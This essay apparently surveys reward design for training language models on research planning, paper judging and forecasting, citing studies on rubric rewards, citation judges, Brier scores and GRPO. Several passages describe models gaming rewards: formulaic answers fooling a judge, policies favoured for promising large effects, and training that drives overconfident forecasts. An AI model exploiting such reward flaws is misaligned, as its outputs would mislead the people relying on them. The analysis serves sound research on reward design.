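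In the middle, the ladder ranks learned reward models above human experts. That order is debatable because people noticed the formulaic answers that fooled Liu and colleagues' gold-standard judge.

The tiers apply to single claims, and one piece of research usually includes claims from several tiers. An automated telescope's follow-up observations can confirm that it pointed at the right object but leave its interpretation of the spectrum unchecked. Ding and colleagues warn that the best-checked claim in a report tends to make the others seem more credible. The battery's measured lifetime could have this effect on the explanation given for it.

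Economic theory has the same problem. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, used language models to design incentives for honest grading in three ways: one careful pass, a pair of models in which one attacked the other's claims, and a team with a reviewer. The pair caught three of its own false claims. The single pass produced the most finished-looking work, though it had been checked the least. The comparison covered only one problem and one operator, and Koren's methods address only the mathematics, so they could not determine whether the results matter economically.

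### Training on what papers did

A published paper records what one group of researchers did to solve a problem, and a model can turn that record into a rubric. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used a model to extract a research goal, ten rubric items and a reference solution from each of about 6,900 machine-learning papers.

The policy, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, was given only the goal and wrote a research plan. A frozen copy of the same model, given the rubric and the reference solution, graded the plan. A rubric item counted only if the relevant part of the plan also met seven general guidelines, such as justifying its choices and keeping costs down. The reward was the share of items met, minus 1 if the plan ran over 750 words or broke the format.

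Experts then compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 goals, with three experts per goal.

| What the experts compared | Trained model's plan preferred |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meeting the goal's requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely research results | 73.4% |
| Clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

This is better evidence than most rubric studies offer, because people judged the plans and didn't simply reapply the rubric. But nobody carried out any of the plans, so the row on likely results records a prediction.

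The reward is a plausible cause of the lower feasibility score. During training, the policy's own grader gave the plans rising scores for cost-efficiency, while Claude Sonnet 4, which was not used in training, gave them falling ones. The two graders' overall scores also diverged after about step 120, and Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100.

The rubric measures whether a plan resembles the published work. One goal is to build a system that keeps improving the instructions AI models use to operate software tools. Its rubric requires the system to decide when to stop revising by comparing consecutive versions of the instructions. That is one reasonable stopping rule, but the goal never mentions it, and a plan to stop when the tools' error rate levels off might lose the point. Experts rated 84% of the rubric items as at least necessary for a good plan, so most items aren't this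 arbitrary. Still, this kind of reward can penalize a sound plan for differing from what one team did.

### Training on citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) use the research community's response to a paper as the training signal. They built about 720,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and period, with one paper in each pair cited significantly more than the other. A judge read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them, and earned a reward of 1 for picking the more cited paper.

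Training raised a 30-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. On papers published after the training period, its accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.1%. Training also raised its accuracy at predicting which of two conference submissions had received higher review scores, from 76.8% to 88.5%. The judge still gained 8 to 12 points when the pairs were matched by author and institution, or by topic, so it hadn't merely learned which laboratories or topics are popular.

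Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train a policy that proposes follow-up research. The policy wrote several ideas for each paper, and each idea's reward was the share of the others it beat. By majority vote, three leading language models preferred the trained policy's ideas to the untrained policy's 81.5% of the time.

However, they also trained a policy with the same small judge before that judge was trained on citations, and the policy won 73.0% of the time. Nearly three-quarters of the gain over a 50% win rate therefore did not depend on citation data.

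Citations measure how much other researchers used or discussed a paper, which may be because it was correct, fashionable or famously wrong. The judge sees only titles and abstracts, so it can't examine the data behind a claim. It may well rate a proposal from the policy higher for promising a large effect than a small one, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the effect exists. The researchers acknowledge that nobody tested the ideas.

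### What happened when people carried out the ideas

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested a different set of ideas by having researchers carry them out. In an earlier study, experts had rated research proposals on language models, some written by people and some by a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and judged the AI proposals more novel. In the 2025 study, 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned proposal, spending about 100 hours on average, and wrote a short paper on it. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing whether the ideas came from people or the AI system.

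| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before → after | Human ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | 4.91 → 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | 4.40 → 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | 4.83 → 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | 4.60 → 3.97 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on every measure, but their scores fell significantly more and ended up lower on all of them. With only 24 AI projects and 19 human ones, though, the final difference could be due to chance. People spent less time on the AI ideas (94 hours compared with 113), but reviewers rated the code and its faithfulness to the original idea about the same for both groups.

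Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the method would work. When reviewers could see results, they also noticed weak baselines, unsuitable measures and high computing costs. Reviewers had praised one AI proposal for its plan to have native speakers of several languages rate a model's answers. The researcher who carried it out used a language model instead to save time and money, and a reviewer then criticized the lack of human evaluation. Researchers replaced a planned human study in this way for six AI ideas, but excluding those ideas did not change the conclusions.

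Proposal scores were mostly only weakly correlated with the scores after execution, and the correlation was negative for excitement about AI ideas. A policy trained on proposal ratings could therefore get more reward by promising expensive studies and large effects. Newer models than Claude 3.5 Sonnet may propose better research, but that wouldn't make untested proposals easier to judge.

### Running the experiment as the reward

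In machine learning, a program can sometimes carry out a research idea. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turns a model's research ideas into code and runs them. For such a setup, *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) scores an idea for improving a model's training by the accuracy the trained model reaches, and gives 0 if the code fails.

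This reward is tied much more closely to real outcomes than a judge's opinion is. It raised the average quality of the policy's ideas but did not improve the best ones, because the policy converged on simple ideas.

Average reward is the wrong goal for discovery, even when each measurement is accurate, because it can favor a reliable idea over a better one. Suppose a simple idea always runs and reaches 50% accuracy, while an ambitious one reaches 70% when it runs but its code fails six times in ten. If failed runs score zero, the average reward is 0.50 for the simple idea and 0.28 for the ambitious one, so training favors the simple one. A scientist with time for several attempts would prefer the ambitious idea, since only the best result matters.

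### How to score a forecast

Companies can run few experiments of this kind, but their plans depend on forecasts, and most forecasts eventually have answers. The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score,

(p − y)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, so the training reward is the score with a minus sign in front.

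Suppose the memo gives a 70% chance that the regulator will issue new import licenses by the end of June. If it does, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and if it doesn't, the score is 0.49. When the true chance is *q*, the average score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. The second is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so a forecaster does best on average by stating the true chance. If the true chance is 70%, saying 70% scores 0.21 on average, saying 50% scores 0.25, and saying 100% scores 0.30. Scores with this property are called proper. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one is not proper, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes that such a reward is likely to make a model overconfident.

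GRPO can undo the benefit. Suppose the true chance of an event is 90% and the policy samples two forecasts, 85% and 95%. The 95% forecast scores better by 0.02 if the event happens, and the 85% forecast scores better by 0.18 if it doesn't. The first case is nine times as common and the second difference is nine times as large, so the two forecasts score equally well on average, as they should. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes both differences the same size. The 95% forecast then does better on average because it wins nine times out of ten, and training pushes the policy toward certainty.

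Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *AlphaBet* that the division can also distort forecasts with more than two outcomes, sometimes in other directions. In their experiments, the division made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the top choice was right. They subtract the group average but leave out the division.

### Training on resolved events

Several teams have now trained forecasters this way. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 yes-or-no questions drawn from news, such as whether the US would suspend its 50% tariffs on Indian imports by March 2026. The model saw only articles published before a cutoff date. On 965 new questions, training with the Brier reward improved the average score from 0.186 to 0.165.

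About 28.5% of the test events happened, so giving every event a 28.5% chance would score 0.204. The untrained model beat that score by 0.018 and the trained one by 0.039, more than twice as much. Part of the gain may come from learning that most such events don't happen. But the model also became slightly better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones, which a lower average forecast can't explain.

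Ye and colleagues trained a model that searches for its own evidence. It forecast the same event on several dates before the outcome, using only articles available by each date. They scored each forecast by adding the squared errors for every outcome, which gives a score from 0 to 2. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) uses this scale for questions with several possible outcomes. Assigning equal probabilities to every outcome would have scored 0.771 on their main test. Training improved the model's score from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised the accuracy of its top choice from 41.6% to 50.5%. Further tests showed that the model had become better both at finding evidence and at turning evidence into probabilities.

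These results are encouraging, and the reward doesn't depend on a judge's taste. Four problems limit how far it can extend.

A model can't be rewarded for a forecast about next year until the outcome is known. Developers get around this by using events that have already happened, but only after the model's training data ended, so the model hasn't seen the outcomes. *FutureWorld* (2026) instead describes training on live questions, and forecasts improved over eight days of training. Neither approach gives quick feedback on whether a market entry pays off after five years.

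People write too few forecasting questions for large-scale training. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used a model to write about 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles, and 52,000 of the questions passed checks. Forecasting the same event from several dates also adds training tasks, but those forecasts all depend on one outcome, so chance affects them together. Ye and colleagues' 3,965 training tasks came from only 1,028 events. Questions drawn from news also cover public events more than companies' private decisions.

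**Leaked answers.** *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes leaks through the evidence given to a model from leaks through its training data. A search engine can cause the first kind by returning an article updated after the event. Questions can also leak the answer. More than 40% of those Chandak and colleagues had selected contained it, and training without removing such leaks made the model worse at forecasting. Chandak and colleagues also limited the model's evidence to articles from at least a month before the outcome.

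Luck can hide which of two forecasters is better when there are few events to score. Suppose the true chance of each event is 70%, and one forecaster says 70% while an overconfident one says 90%. The overconfident forecaster has a 70% chance of getting the better score on any single event. The forecaster who says 70% does better by 0.04 per event on average, but it takes about 84 independent events for that lead to reach twice its standard error. A training run can supply thousands of events, but a company that enters a new market every few years will have far too few.

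Chandak and colleagues reduced the role of luck by asking for names and places instead of yes or no, since a model with bad reasoning can easily guess a yes-or-no answer. But on hard questions, their version of the Brier reward gave the policy little to gain from guessing. The reward is 1 − (1 − p)² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, where p is the stated probability. If the policy's best guess has a 10% chance of being right and it honestly says so, the guess scores 0.01 on average, while answering "Unknown" with zero confidence scores 0. As a result, the policy answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding a full point for a right answer raised the average reward for such a guess from 0.01 to 0.11 and cut "Unknown" answers to about 4%. The added point doesn't depend on the stated probability, so the policy still gets the highest average reward by stating its confidence honestly.

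Like a judge rewarded only for its score, a forecaster rewarded only for its probabilities has no incentive to give true reasons.

### Why a good record does not settle the recommendation

The memo's recommendation to enter the market is right only if the company would make more profit by entering than by staying out, but the company will only ever see one of those outcomes. *Narrow Decision Models* gives a smaller version of the problem, in which sending a message to one department shows whether it was the right one but, if it wasn't, doesn't show which other department would have been.

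Two advisers might both expect a company to make a profit of $2 million if it enters a market. One thinks it would make $1 million by staying out, and the other thinks $4 million. If the company enters and makes $2 million, both forecasts for entering were correct, but the advisers still disagree about whether it should have entered.

A forecaster's good record can also mislead when the people who acted differ from those who didn't. Suppose 100 companies consider entering a market. The 50 with strong products enter, and 40 of them succeed. The 50 with weak products stay out, although 10 of them would have succeeded. A forecaster that learns from the companies that entered, and can't see how good a product is, will put the chance of success at 80%. This forecast stays accurate for new entrants as long as only strong companies enter. But if a company with a weak product asks for advice, the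 forecaster will also give it an 80% chance, when its real chance is 20%.

Acting on a forecast can also change the outcome. A confident memo may lead the company to spend more on the launch, which makes success more likely, or prompt a rival to cut its prices. Xu and colleagues list this feedback among the open problems in forecasting research. They also cite the M6 forecasting competition, which highlighted the difference between predicting well and making profitable decisions.

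A company can check some counterfactual questions if it can repeat the decision. A retailer with 40 possible cities could choose 20 at random, open stores there, and compare its total sales in the two groups. The difference would estimate the average effect of opening a store, and a developer could use the result as a reward. This method doesn't work for a merger or a single national license, and it doesn't settle how much risk the owners should accept for a given profit.

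### Does skill carry over?

A developer might still hope that training a model on checkable tasks will improve its advice on tasks that can't be checked, because weighing evidence, noticing gaps and judging one's own uncertainty are useful for both. There is some evidence that these skills transfer.

| Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of news events (Chandak and colleagues) | Factual and science questions, with no forecasting | Stated confidence matched accuracy more closely |
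| Plans for medical research (Goel and colleagues) | Plans for machine-learning research | 15% relative gain in rubric scores |
| Citations in computer science (Tong and colleagues) | Citations in physics | Accuracy rose from 64.4% to 70.9% |

The physics gain was real but much smaller than the rise to 81.2% when the judge trained on papers from every field. The medical result is more striking, because the medical model also beat a model trained on general preprints when both wrote plans for the goals in those preprints. Goel and colleagues suggest that the models learned what makes plans thorough and sound in general. The models may also have learned what language-model graders tend to score highly, since human experts evaluated only the machine-learning model's plans.

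The opposing view is that each kind of task needs its own knowledge and its own sense of what matters. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) describes a sharp drop in AI capability between fields with clear answers and those that require judgment under uncertainty. When leading models judged social science research, they performed near chance and rated too much of it favorably. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on Tong and colleagues' citation pairs, but those pairs had clear winners, while selecting research usually means choosing among papers of similar quality.

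Transfer can fail even between much more similar tasks. Chandak and colleagues found that training only on questions with short written answers did not improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions, even though both kinds concern future events and have answers, so they had to train on a mixture. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, reasoning models were less factual than their ordinary counterparts, which also suggests that gains in mathematics and code don't automatically carry over to other tasks.

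Researchers scored all the favorable results in the table with an answer key, a citation count or a rubric. These results show that skills can transfer between measurable tasks, which makes transfer to strategy more plausible but doesn't demonstrate it. Testing transfer to strategy would require decisions that companies can repeat. For example, a retailer could randomly assign some cities to follow a trained model's advice and others to follow the untrained model's, then compare the profits.
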